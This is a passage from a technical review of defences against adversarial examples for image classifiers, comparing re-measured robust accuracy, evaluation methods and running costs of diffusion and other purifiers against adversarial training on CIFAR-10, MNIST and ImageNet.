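
Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that do extra optimisation or iteration at test time. Seven were purifiers, and the other two adjusted the classifier's internal values instead of the image. The table gives the purifiers' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

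| How the purifier changes the image | Reported | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|
| SOAP, using label consistency | 51.02 | 3.7 |
| One step guided by a network that recognises attacks and classes | 65.07 | 12.6 |
| Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model (ADP) | 69.71 | 33.7 |
| Several steps guided by a network that detects attacks | 52.65 | 43.8 |
| Restores agreement between altered copies of the image | 63.83 | 58.4 |
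| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.70 | 61.0 |
| Raises confidence in the class first predicted | 79.2 | 66.6 |

The last four purifiers kept most of their accuracy because the classifiers behind them were already robust, and each classifier was at least as robust without the purifier.

The purifier in the last row changes the image to make the classifier more confident in its first answer, so it never changes that answer, apart from rare rounding errors. The added confidence flattens the loss, leaving gradient attacks with little to follow, so their results can be misleading. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted labels, and measured 66.6% both with and without the purifier.

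Their attack on SOAP took more work. SOAP moves each pixel by the sign of a gradient, and the sign function is flat except where it jumps. The purifier's exact derivative is therefore the identity almost everywhere, except for pixels clipped at black or white. BPDA with the identity gives nearly the correct gradient, but this gradient misses the jumps, where a tiny change to the input reverses one of the purifier's steps. Croce and colleagues averaged the classifier's gradient over all of SOAP's intermediate images, which pushes every stage of purification towards a wrong label. They ran this attack for 1,000 steps on the small CIFAR-10 network.

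The network scored 83.7% on clean images and 3.7% under this attack. The reported 51.02% was its accuracy under FGSM that ignored the purifier, the most damaging of the standard attacks in the original tests. The PGD-trained network of the same size had scored 42.11% under PGD, so SOAP's apparent lead on the small CIFAR-10 network was due to testing it with attacks that ignored the purifier.

Yoon and colleagues tested ADP, their purifier that adds noise and then removes it, with BPDA, although every operation in ADP can be differentiated directly. Croce and colleagues instead used the real gradient, averaged over 200 random runs at each of ten attack steps, and accuracy fell to 33.7%.

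They also found that AutoAttack can overstate a purifier's robustness, because by default it returns the clean image when it fails to fool a classifier. An experimenter who runs it on a robust classifier and feeds the results to a purifier is testing mostly on clean images. The purifier that restores agreement between copies scored 67.0% under this default and 63.9% when the attack returned its best attempt.

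### Why SOAP's own adaptive test missed the weakness

Shi and colleagues did test an attacker who knew about the self-supervised task. The attack used PGD to maximise

L(f_θ(x), y) − β · L_aux(x)

where L_aux is the self-supervised loss that SOAP lowers during purification. With a positive β, the attack looks for images that fool the classifier and also have a low L_aux, so that the purifier finds little to correct. With a negative β, it attacks both tasks at once. Accuracy after purification stayed about the same or rose as they moved β away from zero, and they concluded that knowing the defence did not help the attacker in a straightforward way.

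This attack never runs the purifier. It computes both losses on the attacked image x, but the defence classifies the purified image π(x). Keeping L_aux low also restricts the attacker unnecessarily, because an image with a high L_aux still succeeds if the classifier mislabels it after purification.

This result suggested a problem with the attack. Setting β to zero gives the ordinary purifier-blind attack, so an attacker who can choose β should never do worse than that. Shi and colleagues explain that the extra term obscured the classification gradient. This means the search for adversarial examples had become worse, not that there were fewer to find.

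### The small MNIST network is still untested

Croce and colleagues did not attack SOAP's MNIST networks, which use data reconstruction instead of label consistency. Later evaluations of purifiers, by Kassis and colleagues and others, concentrate on diffusion models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists SOAP among 20 purifiers but does not include it in the experiments. None of this work tests SOAP's 61.88% on the small FCN with an attack through the purifier, so it does not refute that figure, which is the basis for the claim about network size.

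The figure would probably fall under an adaptive attack, because nearly all the FCN's robustness came from purification. With the purifier switched off, it scored 0.58% under PGD. The small CIFAR-10 network also relied on purification, which raised its score from 0.15% to 51.42%, and its robustness did not hold up under an adaptive attack. PGD training gave the FCN 57.07%, so SOAP would lose its lead if an adaptive attack fooled it on just another five digits in a hundred.

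The CIFAR-10 result doesn't show whether SOAP would also fail on MNIST, which differs in ways that could help SOAP. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and reconstructing a digit may constrain the attacker more than label consistency does on a photograph. The missing experiment is to run the attack that broke the CIFAR-10 version on the MNIST version. This would take little compute because the FCN is small, and the attack would need little change.

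### DiffPure from 71% to 46%

Researchers have re-tested DiffPure more often than most purifiers. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a version of AutoAttack that took the purifier into account, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. To save memory, they computed gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation instead of storing the intermediate images. This gives the exact gradient in theory, but in practice the error depends on the numerical solver.

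*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced the adjoint method of computing gradients with a surrogate, a shortened purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Lee and Kim computed gradients through the surrogate and tested the resulting images on the full purifier. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used surrogate gradients.

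Two attacks that experimenters had trusted were much weaker. DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under BPDA and 63.60% under AutoAttack, even when AutoAttack used the better gradients. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT for testing diffusion purifiers. They also tested ADP and measured 33.48% accuracy, almost the same as the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues found.

*ADBM* describes an attack that uses the full purifier. It saves memory by checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest as needed. DiffPure scored 45.83% against this attack with 200 PGD steps and 20 random runs per step. Doubling the runs gave 45.64%, and doubling the steps gave 46.16%. More computation no longer helped this attack, though a different attack could still do better.

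### Three ways to score a random purifier

A random purifier may classify an attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so its robust accuracy depends on how the experimenter counts:

- **Single-run scoring** purifies the final attacked image once and checks the label.
- **Worst-case scoring** purifies the image several times and counts a failure if any run gives a wrong label.
- **Majority-vote scoring** also purifies it several times, but takes the most common label as the defence's answer.

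Suppose an attacked image has the same chance of being mislabeled on every run, and the runs are independent. The table gives the chance that the image counts as correct under each rule, with ten runs for the last two. The vote fails if more than half of the runs are wrong.

| Chance of a wrong label per run | Single run | Worst case | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | over 99.9% |
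| 20% | 80% | 11% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 62% |
| 80% | 20% | almost 0% | 3% |

Voting removes occasional errors but makes frequent ones nearly certain. The scoring rule doesn't affect the results of an ordinary adversarially trained classifier, which always gives the same image the same label. Changing the rule can therefore change how the two defences compare, even under the same attack.

Worst-case scoring suits a system where the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. DiffHammer, a 2024 paper on attacking diffusion purifiers, justifies this scoring with the example of a login system that blocks a user after about ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues point out that a spam filter may allow unlimited attempts.

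DiffHammer is based on the assumption that only some of a purifier's random paths are vulnerable, and it is designed to avoid misleading gradients from the others. In its designers' tests, it reduced DiffPure's worst-case accuracy to 22.66%, compared with 36.91% for a plain PGD attack with full gradients. Kassis and colleagues found errors in earlier gradient code, including mismatched time steps between the forward and backward passes. With corrected gradients, the standard AutoAttack reduced worst-case accuracy to 17.19%, and their own version of DiffHammer reduced it to 10.16%.

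These are DiffPure's main results on CIFAR-10. The classifier was a WRN-28-10 in some tests and a WRN-70-16 in others.

| Attack | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | Single run | 70.64 |
| PGD with EOT, shortened purifier | Single run | 46.84 |
| PGD with EOT, full gradients | Single run | 45.83 |
| Corrected gradients, 10 steps | Single run | 48.05 |
| Corrected gradients, 20 steps | Any of 20 runs on the final image | 30.86 |
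| Corrected gradients, up to 100 steps | Any of 10 runs, checked at every step | 17.19 |
| Corrected gradients, up to 100 steps | Majority of 10 runs | 39.45 |

Better gradients explain the fall from 71% to about 46%. Most of the further fall to 17% comes from the worst-case scoring, since the corrected gradients gave 48.05% on a single run, no lower than the two earlier results. The worst-case attack checks ten purifications at each step and stops at the first error, so over 100 steps it has up to 1,000 chances to find one, rather than the ten that "ten runs" suggests.

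Kassis and colleagues compare their 48.05% with 62.11% from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). This comparison makes the gain from their gradients look larger than it was, because the 62.11% is for a version of DiffPure whose diffusion model had extra training on attacked images. The 2024 paper reports 55.96% for the ordinary version and 48.93% under a longer attack.

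### An attack without the usual budget

Kassis and colleagues recommend majority voting as a better way to use a random purifier, and then show how to defeat it. They argue that ordinary attacks change each pixel sharply relative to its neighbours, and that the purifier's noise easily hides these changes. Their low-frequency attack makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels. It passes the image through a chain of filters, with a different filter at every pixel, and adjusts the filters by gradient descent to make the classifier mislabel the image.

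With a majority vote over 128 purified copies, DiffPure scored 3.13% on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-70-16 and 2.73% with a WRN-28-10. On ImageNet, where memory limited the vote to fewer copies, it scored 0.00% with all three classifiers tested.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 46%, because the attack can change pixel values by more than 8/255. It is limited instead to a score of 0.05 on LPIPS, which measures how different two images look according to the internal features of a neural network. Kassis and colleagues take that threshold from earlier work and argue that the changes are imperceptible. The result matters for security because a real attacker has no reason to keep to an ℓ∞ budget. But it doesn't favour adversarial training, since an adversarially trained WRN-28-10 fell to 0.78% under the same attack.

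### Whether randomness counts as robustness

Liu and colleagues argue that DiffPure is robust mainly because it is random. They gave the attacker the random numbers the purifier would use, which turns the purifier into a fixed function. The purifiers lost most of their robustness only when the attacker knew all the random numbers. Liu and Wei report that accuracy fell to 16.8% in this test. Its closeness to the 17.19% under worst-case scoring is a coincidence. That result came from an attacker who did not know the random numbers but had many tries.

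EOT doesn't fully remove this protection, because it finds the direction that works best on average over the random draws, which can be quite different from the best direction for any particular draw. Liu and Wei therefore divide a purifier's measured robustness into the part that remains when the attacker knows the random draws and the part that comes from the attacker not knowing them. If the 16.8% and the 46% are comparable, about 29 of DiffPure's 46 points come from the second part.

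In the same paper, DiffPure shrank the average ℓ2 radius of a small neighbourhood of images from 1.00 to 0.24 when the random draws were fixed, so it removed most of an attacker's change. When the draws were left free, purifying the same clean image repeatedly spread the results over a radius of 3.28, so DiffPure also adds random changes much larger than the perturbations it removes.

An attacker who knows how the purifier works still can't remove those 29 points if the defender draws new random numbers for each image, keeps them secret and allows only one attempt. If the attacker can retry freely, the defender loses most of the 29 points. Majority voting limits the benefit of retrying, but DiffPure still scored only 39.45% with it, and each answer then requires ten purifications.

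Keeping the purifier secret may add little protection. Wang and colleagues attacked one diffusion purifier and tested the resulting images on eight other purifiers, including simple filters, image compression and diffusion models. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the images fooled these other defences 80.4% of the time on average. The attacker had no access to the target purifiers, but they were all paired with the same classifier as the purifier originally attacked.

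### Training the purifier on attacks

Another response is to make the purifier better at removing perturbations. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned diffusion models on images containing perturbations chosen to fool a classifier, a form of adversarial training for the purifier. Fine-tuning raised DiffPure's accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76% under PGD with 200 steps and 20 random runs per step. The fine-tuned models were also more robust when the attacker knew the random draws, so the gain did not come only from randomness.

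The gains were smaller on ImageNet, whose images are harder. The same training raised accuracy there from 35.31% to 35.83% at a budget of 4/255. Liu and colleagues suggest that, as with adversarially trained classifiers, larger gains may require "sufficient model capacity and a large amount of data". If they are right, a robust purifier would need the extra parameters that purification was supposed to avoid.

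*ADBM* trains a diffusion model to go directly from a noisy attacked image to the clean original, whereas DiffPure relies on noise to make attacked and clean images look alike. On CIFAR-10, its purifier was on average 4.4 points more robust than DiffPure.

### TARO's reported survival

TARO, which Wesego and Rooshenas introduced in May 2026, has the highest reported accuracy under the low-frequency attack. It changes the image in small steps towards a target built from two denoised versions:

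target = u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c)

TARO gets u_f by adding a little noise to the current image and then removing it. It gets u_c the same way with more noise, which removes more of the attack but also more detail. The factor γ sets how much detail to restore. The best value against ℓ∞ attacks was 1.5, which goes past u_f to exaggerate the difference between u_f and u_c.

The basic version with two noise levels scored 88.27% on CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT at 8/255, using an approximate gradient for the purifier. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack with EOT and differentiated through the whole process, the same version scored 71.09% on 128 images. A hybrid version did better, with 87.50%. It adds a second network that models what perturbations look like, which makes the purifier larger. Because that network is trained on generated attacks, the defense may depend on training on similar attacks.

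The hybrid is the only version of TARO with a reported result under the low-frequency attack. It scored 90.10%, compared with 85.41% for AAOpt, an earlier purifier by the same two researchers, and 0.0% for a DiffPure-style purifier. The test used 64 images and three trials, so one image changes a trial's score by about 1.6 points.

The hybrid did slightly better under this attack than under AutoAttack. The samples are too small to establish which score is really higher, but one would expect the low-frequency attack to do far more damage, since it has no ℓ∞ limit and had reduced other defences almost to zero. TARO may remove smooth changes unusually well, or an attack designed for DiffPure may not suit a purifier that works by optimisation. Many earlier purifiers looked robust because they were tested with attacks that didn't suit them.

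An attack that another team designed for TARO would help decide between these explanations. Wang and colleagues' July 2026 experiments did not include TARO.

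## Accuracy and cost of both defences on the same classifier

A fair comparison uses the same classifier design for both defences and tests each with the strongest attack known for it. That attack is usually AutoAttack for an adversarially trained classifier and, for a random purifier, PGD with EOT, which averages gradients over several runs.

### Results by classifier size

Besides SOAP, DiffPure and ADBM, these comparisons include four other purifiers, all built on diffusion models:

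- Lee and Kim repeat DiffPure's cycle of adding and removing noise eight times, with little noise in the first cycles and more in the last. They then take a vote over ten purified copies.
- Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, add far more noise than DiffPure. To keep the image recognisable, they pull it back towards a random point at a set distance from the input.
- Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, add more noise to the regions that most activate the classifier and less elsewhere.
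- Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, preserve the broad, slowly varying parts of the input, which attacks change least, and regenerate the fine detail.

The table lists the classifiers from smallest to largest, with ImageNet last. The ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. A dash means that no source in the table gives a result under an adaptive attack, though one may exist elsewhere.

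| Classifier and dataset | Defence | Clean | Robust | Attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet, 0.17 million parameters, CIFAR-10 | PGD training | 74.23 | 42.11 | PGD | Shi and colleagues |
| | SOAP | 83.7 | 3.7 | PGD through SOAP | Croce and colleagues |
| FCN, 0.24 million, MNIST | PGD training | 76.82 | 57.07 | PGD | Shi and colleagues |
| | SOAP | 97.56 | – | – | Shi and colleagues |
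| ResNet-18, 11.2 million, CIFAR-10 | RSLAD | 83.38 | 51.49 | AutoAttack | Zi and colleagues |
| | Any purifier | – | – | – | – |
| WRN-28-10, 36.5 million, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 87.51 | 63.38 | AutoAttack | Lee and Kim |
| | SOAP | 91.89 | 4.56 | PGD with EOT | *ADBM* |
| | DiffPure | 90.07 | 46.84 | PGD with EOT | Lee and Kim |
| | NADD | 90.22 | 59.52 | PGD with EOT | Nguyen and colleagues |
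| WRN-70-16, 267 million, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 93.25 | 70.72 | AutoAttack | *ADBM* |
| | ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | PGD with EOT | *ADBM* |
| | NADD | 90.68 | 60.01 | PGD with EOT | Nguyen and colleagues |
| | Frequency purifier | 92.52 | 62.50 | PGD with EOT | Pei and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Adversarial training | 63.86 | 39.11 | PGD | Lee and Kim |
| | Lee and Kim's purifier | 70.74 | 42.15 | PGD with EOT | Lee and Kim |
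| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | Adversarial training | 79.5 | 50.3 | AutoAttack | *ADBM* |
| | ADBM | 79.5 | 25.2 | PGD with EOT | *ADBM* |

In the 2021 CIFAR-10 experiment, SOAP did about as badly on WRN-28-10 as on the small network. Shi and colleagues' PGD training beat it by about 37 points or more on each.

The newer purifiers do much better, but adversarial training still has higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It leads the best purifier in the table by about 4 points on WRN-28-10 and 8 points on WRN-70-16. NADD's clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher than adversarial training's on WRN-28-10, but on WRN-70-16 the adversarially trained network is at least as accurate on clean images as any of the three purifiers listed.

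This WRN-70-16 also owes some of its robustness to a diffusion model. According to *ADBM*, its developers trained it on about 50 million generated images. On this evidence, a diffusion model helps more as a source of training images than as a purifier, and the developer can discard it afterwards.

The closest result to the missing ResNet-18 comparison comes from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Lee and Kim list an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 93.08% clean accuracy and 52.83% under AutoAttack, at a budget of 8/255. Their own purifier, in front of a WRN-28-10, had 95.55% clean accuracy and 49.65% under PGD with EOT. The ResNet-18 was therefore more robust with under a third of the WRN-28-10's parameters, not counting the purifier's.

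The ImageNet results conflict. Purification beats adversarial training by 3 percentage points in Lee and Kim's tests but trails it by 25 in *ADBM*, which used only 100 of the 1,000 classes. Fewer classes should make the task easier, yet DiffPure scored 22.2% on the 100 classes and 38.71% on the full set. Part of the reason may be that Lee and Kim's ImageNet attack took only 20 steps, while the standard attack in *ADBM* takes 200. The two teams also used different diffusion models.

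Reported scores on the full set are higher for newer purifiers, ranging from 44.23% for NADD to about 60% for both methods by Pei and colleagues, but these tests also used short attacks. Nguyen and colleagues label their ImageNet comparison "AutoAttack", although its scores for competing methods match those Lee and Kim measured with PGD.

A change to a purifier can also raise clean accuracy while lowering robustness. Lee and Kim tested a purifier that pulls each image towards the input while removing noise. On CIFAR-10, the pull raised clean accuracy from 87.70% to 89.96% but lowered robust accuracy from 38.44% to 24.06%. With a different measure of similarity, clean accuracy was 93.75% and robust accuracy was 6.88%. The pull restores the perturbation along with the detail, so NADD sets a minimum distance from the input as well as a maximum.

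### Why AutoAttack can flatter a random purifier

The choice of attack decides which defence appears to win. These are robust accuracies on WRN-28-10 at 8/255, with EOT added to PGD for the purifiers:

| Defence | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 63.38 | 66.01 |
| DiffPure | 63.60 | 46.84 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 70.47 | 55.82 |
| NADD | 71.09 | 59.52 |
| *Divide and Conquer* purifier | 80.45 | 59.38 |
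| Frequency purifier | 77.35 | 59.39 |

Under AutoAttack, every purifier scores higher than adversarial training. Under PGD, every purifier scores lower.

*ADBM* tested DiffPure on WRN-70-16 with AutoAttack and PGD, and gave both attacks DiffPure's full gradient, averaged over 20 runs at each step. DiffPure's accuracy was 62.70% under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD, so poor gradients don't explain the difference.

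A more likely cause is how AutoAttack chooses its step size. Its versions of PGD track the highest loss so far and shorten their steps when the loss stops rising. This works well on a static classifier, where the same image always gives the same loss, but with a random purifier the loss changes from run to run. One run can by chance give a high loss that later steps rarely exceed, so the attack shortens its steps too soon. Plain PGD keeps its step size fixed. *ADBM* suggests that randomness disturbs the step-size adjustment, but doesn't test this directly.

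AutoAttack is sometimes a stronger attack on a purifier than PGD with EOT. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, NADD scored 81.03% under AutoAttack and 85.30% under PGD with EOT. Testers should therefore run both and report the lower score.

The accuracies near 60% for the two purifiers by Pei and colleagues may still be too high, because the attacks in both papers used gradients from a shortened version of the purifier. On DiffPure with a WRN-70-16, this kind of attack left 51.13% accuracy, while the full-gradient attack in *ADBM* left 45.83%. Both papers by Pei and colleagues also list DiffPure at 56.84% on WRN-28-10. This looks like a copying error, because it is exactly ten points above Lee and Kim's figure.

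### A larger classifier behind the same purifier

WRN-70-16 has about seven times as many parameters as WRN-28-10. The table shows how much robust accuracy each defence gained from the larger network, under the same kinds of PGD attack as before. Both adversarial training recipes are by Gowal and colleagues.

| Defence | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, generated images | 66.01 | 69.03 | 3.0 |
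| Adversarial training, other extra images | 65.93 | 68.66 | 2.7 |
| ADP | 33.48 | 37.11 | 3.6 |
| DiffPure | 46.84 | 51.13 | 4.3 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 55.82 | 56.88 | 1.1 |
| NADD | 59.52 | 60.01 | 0.5 |
| *Divide and Conquer* purifier | 59.38 | 59.79 | 0.4 |
| Frequency purifier | 59.39 | 62.50 | 3.1 |

The larger network raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 points for the purifiers and 2.9 for adversarial training, a difference too small to mean much. The purifier tests used 512 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. The gains are more precise than that because both networks were tested on the same images, but gains of half a point could still be chance. In the full-gradient tests of *ADBM*, DiffPure showed no gain, scoring 42.4% on WRN-28-10 and 42.2% on WRN-70-16.

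These results may not hold for other classifiers. *ADBM* also tested DiffPure with a vision transformer with 90.6% clean accuracy, and robust accuracy was only 25.0%, 17 points lower than with the WRN-28-10. A purified image still differs from the original, and those differences affect some classifiers more than others. The small ResNet from the 2021 experiment had almost the same clean accuracy as this transformer, 90.54%. It may behave quite differently from the transformer, but it wouldn't necessarily reach the 42% robust accuracy of the large networks. Testing one diffusion purifier with classifiers from 0.17 million parameters upwards would settle this.

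### Attacks not seen in training

Purification does best against attacks that an adversarially trained network was not trained on. *ADBM* compares purifiers with networks trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, testing both under ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, so an ℓ1 budget of 12 lets the attacker change twelve values from 0 to 1.

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the perturbation budgets were 8/255 for ℓ∞, 12 for ℓ1 and 1 for ℓ2. The ℓ∞ budget was 4/255 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64 by 64 pixel images, and on ImageNet-100. ImageNet-100 has larger images, and its budgets were 75 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2. The evaluation used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks and PGD with EOT on the purifiers.

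| Dataset and classifier | Defence | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | Adversarial training | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 |
| | DiffPure | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| | ADBM | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | Adversarial training | 64.00 | 0.14 | 5.07 |
| | ADBM | 47.9 | 51.2 | 65.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | Adversarial training | 38.41 | 10.73 | 27.21 |
| | ADBM | 29.3 | 46.0 | 38.1 |
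| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | 50.3 | 3.9 | 23.8 |
| | ADBM | 25.2 | 58.6 | 61.3 |

Adversarial training is more accurate than purification in every ℓ∞ comparison and less accurate in every ℓ1 and ℓ2 comparison, often by 30 points or more. ADBM's purifier was also trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, and DiffPure's was trained on none, so neither was trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks.

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 budget of 1 is easier for a purifier in one respect, because it allows a smaller total change than the full ℓ∞ budget. A purifier that adds the same amount of noise everywhere can hide a smaller change more easily. An adversarially trained network has learned to resist many tiny changes, but an ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacker can make a few large ones.

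A developer who expects ℓ2 attacks can train on them, which removes most of the gap. In Lee and Kim's comparison at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the best WRN-28-10 trained for that norm scored 78.80% under AutoAttack. The purifiers' lower scores across the two attacks were 83.59% for Lee and Kim's and 81.03% for NADD. With WRN-70-16, the scores were 82.32% for adversarial training, 83.75% for Lee and Kim's purifier and 82.15% for NADD. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the adversarially trained networks in such comparisons were trained for the norm used in the test, while one purifier can serve for several norms.

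Purifiers also did well against attackers who could only query the defended system. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ADBM kept at least 90.7% accuracy under three query attacks, two of which used 5,000 search steps. The adversarially trained WRN-70-16 scored between 76.3% and 82.1%. Some of ADBM's advantage probably comes from randomness. These attacks compare the answers to successive queries, and a random purifier makes those comparisons unreliable. An attacker who repeated each query and averaged the answers might do better.

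Purification doesn't protect against every new attack. The low-frequency attack by Kassis and colleagues reduced the accuracy of both DiffPure and an adversarially trained network to almost zero. All the classifiers in these comparisons were large, so it is unknown whether the ℓ1 and ℓ2 results would hold for a small one.

### Training and running costs

The amount of computation adversarial training needs depends on the classifier's size. For a network with 0.17 million parameters, even eight times the computation of ordinary training is little.

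A developer doesn't have to train a diffusion model for purification if a suitable one has already been published. Otherwise, the developer has to train a large network, however small the classifier is. *ADBM* used a published model for CIFAR-10 but trained its own for the other three datasets. Its purifier then needs a further 30,000 training steps, about a tenth of the original number. With 128 images per step, that is about 77 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, and each pass requires computing attacks. However, the developer can reuse the trained purifier with another classifier. A purifier trained for a WRN-70-16 scored 45.1% when used with a WRN-28-10, almost the same as the 45.3% scored by a purifier trained for the WRN-28-10.

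An adversarially trained classifier takes no extra time to run. Among the purifiers that Croce and colleagues timed, ADP took 176 times as long as the classifier alone, and only SOAP was slower, at 518 times. The two fastest took 4 and 8 times as long, but one raised robust accuracy only from 7.7% to 12.6% and the other didn't raise it at all.

A diffusion purifier's running time depends mainly on its number of denoising steps. *ADBM* reports times for CIFAR-10 on an NVIDIA 3090 graphics processor, and Nguyen and colleagues report times for ImageNet on the much faster H100.

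| Images | Purifier | Denoising steps | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ADBM, shortest version | 1 | 0.060 |
| CIFAR-10 | ADBM, main version | 5 | 0.248 |
| CIFAR-10 | Original DiffPure | 100 | 4.420 |
| ImageNet | NADD | 29 | 1.08 |
| ImageNet | DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 |
| ImageNet | Lee and Kim's purifier | 620 | 46.98 |

The 620 steps in the last row purify one copy of the image. Lee and Kim's full method purifies ten copies and takes a vote on their classifications, which would take nearly eight minutes if the processor handled the copies one at a time.

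Most of these steps may be unnecessary. ADBM averaged 53.5% over the three norms on CIFAR-10 with five steps and 52.8% with one. Using so few steps works only with DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise between steps and can make long jumps. With DiffPure's original kind of sampler, a single step reduced clean accuracy to 17.58%.

Even one step is a problem for small devices. Developers use small networks where memory, power or time is short, but a small classifier does little to reduce the resources purification needs. On the 3090, each denoising step took about 0.044 seconds, which leaves about 0.016 seconds of the one-step total for the WRN-70-16 and everything else. A classifier that took no time would cut the total by at most about a quarter.

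Purification also uses a lot of memory. The diffusion model in *ADBM* has 104 million parameters, about 600 times as many as the small ResNet, and takes up about 416 MB at 32 bits per parameter. Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-82-8, which scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, is smaller than this purifier alone. The distilled MobileNetV2, with only 2.3 million parameters, reached 50.17%, higher than DiffPure in front of a WRN-28-10, though the MobileNetV2's clean accuracy was almost 7 points lower.

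A device could send its images to a server for purification, but the server could run a large robust classifier instead. *ADBM* leaves open whether a much smaller diffusion model could purify images well. Until someone finds one that can, adversarial training is the more practical defence for a small device.

### Purifiers trained on attacks

A developer can also combine the two defences by training the purifier adversarially and leaving the classifier unchanged. Lin, Li and colleagues do this in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024), using purifiers that fill in missing parts of an image.

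AToP first adds random noise to the image and hides patches of it. In one version, four masks each hide a different quarter of the image. The purifier fills in each hidden quarter, and AToP builds the final image from only the filled-in quarters. The classifier therefore receives no pixels directly from the attacked image, although the purifier uses the visible pixels to fill in the hidden ones.

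Lin and colleagues start with a purifier trained on clean images and fine-tune it to minimise

L_org + λ · L(f(π(x + δ)), y)

where L_org is the purifier's original training loss, L is the classification loss and λ is 0.1. They use FGSM to find a perturbation δ that raises L, then update only the purifier π. The first term keeps the output realistic and close to the input, and the second penalises changes that mislead the classifier f. The random damage is meant to stop the purifier from learning only how to undo FGSM.

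On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10, AToP's fine-tuning raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.57% to 72.85% for one purifier and from 44.73% to 59.18% for another. On CIFAR-100, the second purifier gained only 1.8 points. Even with EOT, AutoAttack may have overstated the robustness of a randomized purifier. The accuracy of Lee and Kim's purifier fell by almost 15 points when they switched to PGD, so AToP's 72.85% is not good evidence that it beats adversarial training.

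*ADBM* applies a similar idea to a diffusion model. An ordinary diffusion model learns to predict the random noise n in a noisy image. ADBM trains on a mixture of the clean image x, the noise n and an adversarial perturbation a:

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · n + s(t) · a

Here α(t) is the factor from DiffPure that falls as the noise level t increases. The weight s(t) is √α(T) at the highest noise level T, where x(t) is simply the attacked image with noise added, and falls to zero at t = 0. The model learns to predict

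n + s(t) · a / √(1 − α(t))

This is everything in x(t) except the clean image, divided by √(1 − α(t)), so a perfect prediction at level T would recover x in one step. *ADBM* proves that the average squared error of one-step purification is at most a constant times the training loss, whereas Nie and colleagues' bound for DiffPure always includes the size of the perturbation. *ADBM*'s bound doesn't guarantee robustness to every attack, because the training loss covers only perturbations like those in training. The loss also can't reach zero in practice, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one.

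ADBM finds a by running three PGD steps against the classifier's loss on the denoised image. It keeps t and n fixed within each training step, which avoids averaging over many random runs. Leaving out the classifier's loss, or letting either t or n vary, lowered average accuracy over the three norms from 53.5% to about 50%, close to DiffPure's 49.1%.

### A purifier in front of a robust classifier

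Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier usually makes the classifier less robust in tests with strong attacks. Nie and colleagues reported that the purifier helped, but their attack relied on inaccurate gradients. Croce and colleagues found four test-time defences that weakened a robust classifier. Three were purifiers, and the fourth, which adjusts the classifier's internal values, lowered accuracy from 53.9% to 52.2%.

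The table gives their results for the three purifiers, along with Lee and Kim's results for a diffusion purifier at two noise levels. All are on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Purifier | Classifier alone | With purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 63.0 | 61.0 |
| Follows a network that detects attacks | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| Restores agreement between altered copies | 59.4 | 58.4 |
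| Diffusion, less noise, TRADES classifier | 55.32 | 54.02 |
| Diffusion, more noise, TRADES classifier | 55.32 | 51.52 |
| Diffusion, less noise, stronger classifier | 69.03 | 58.24 |
| Diffusion, more noise, stronger classifier | 69.03 | 52.97 |

At the higher noise level, the stronger classifier lost 16 points and the TRADES one lost 4, leaving both near 52%. An ordinary WRN-28-10 behind a similar purifier at that noise level scored 50% to 51%, so the purifier had cancelled nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. This is probably because the first two classifiers had trained on attacked images and not on purified ones, which contain different errors.

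Training the classifier on the purifier's output might avoid this mismatch. Lin and colleagues describe one earlier method that trained only the classifier this way and another that trained the purifier and classifier together, which was slow.
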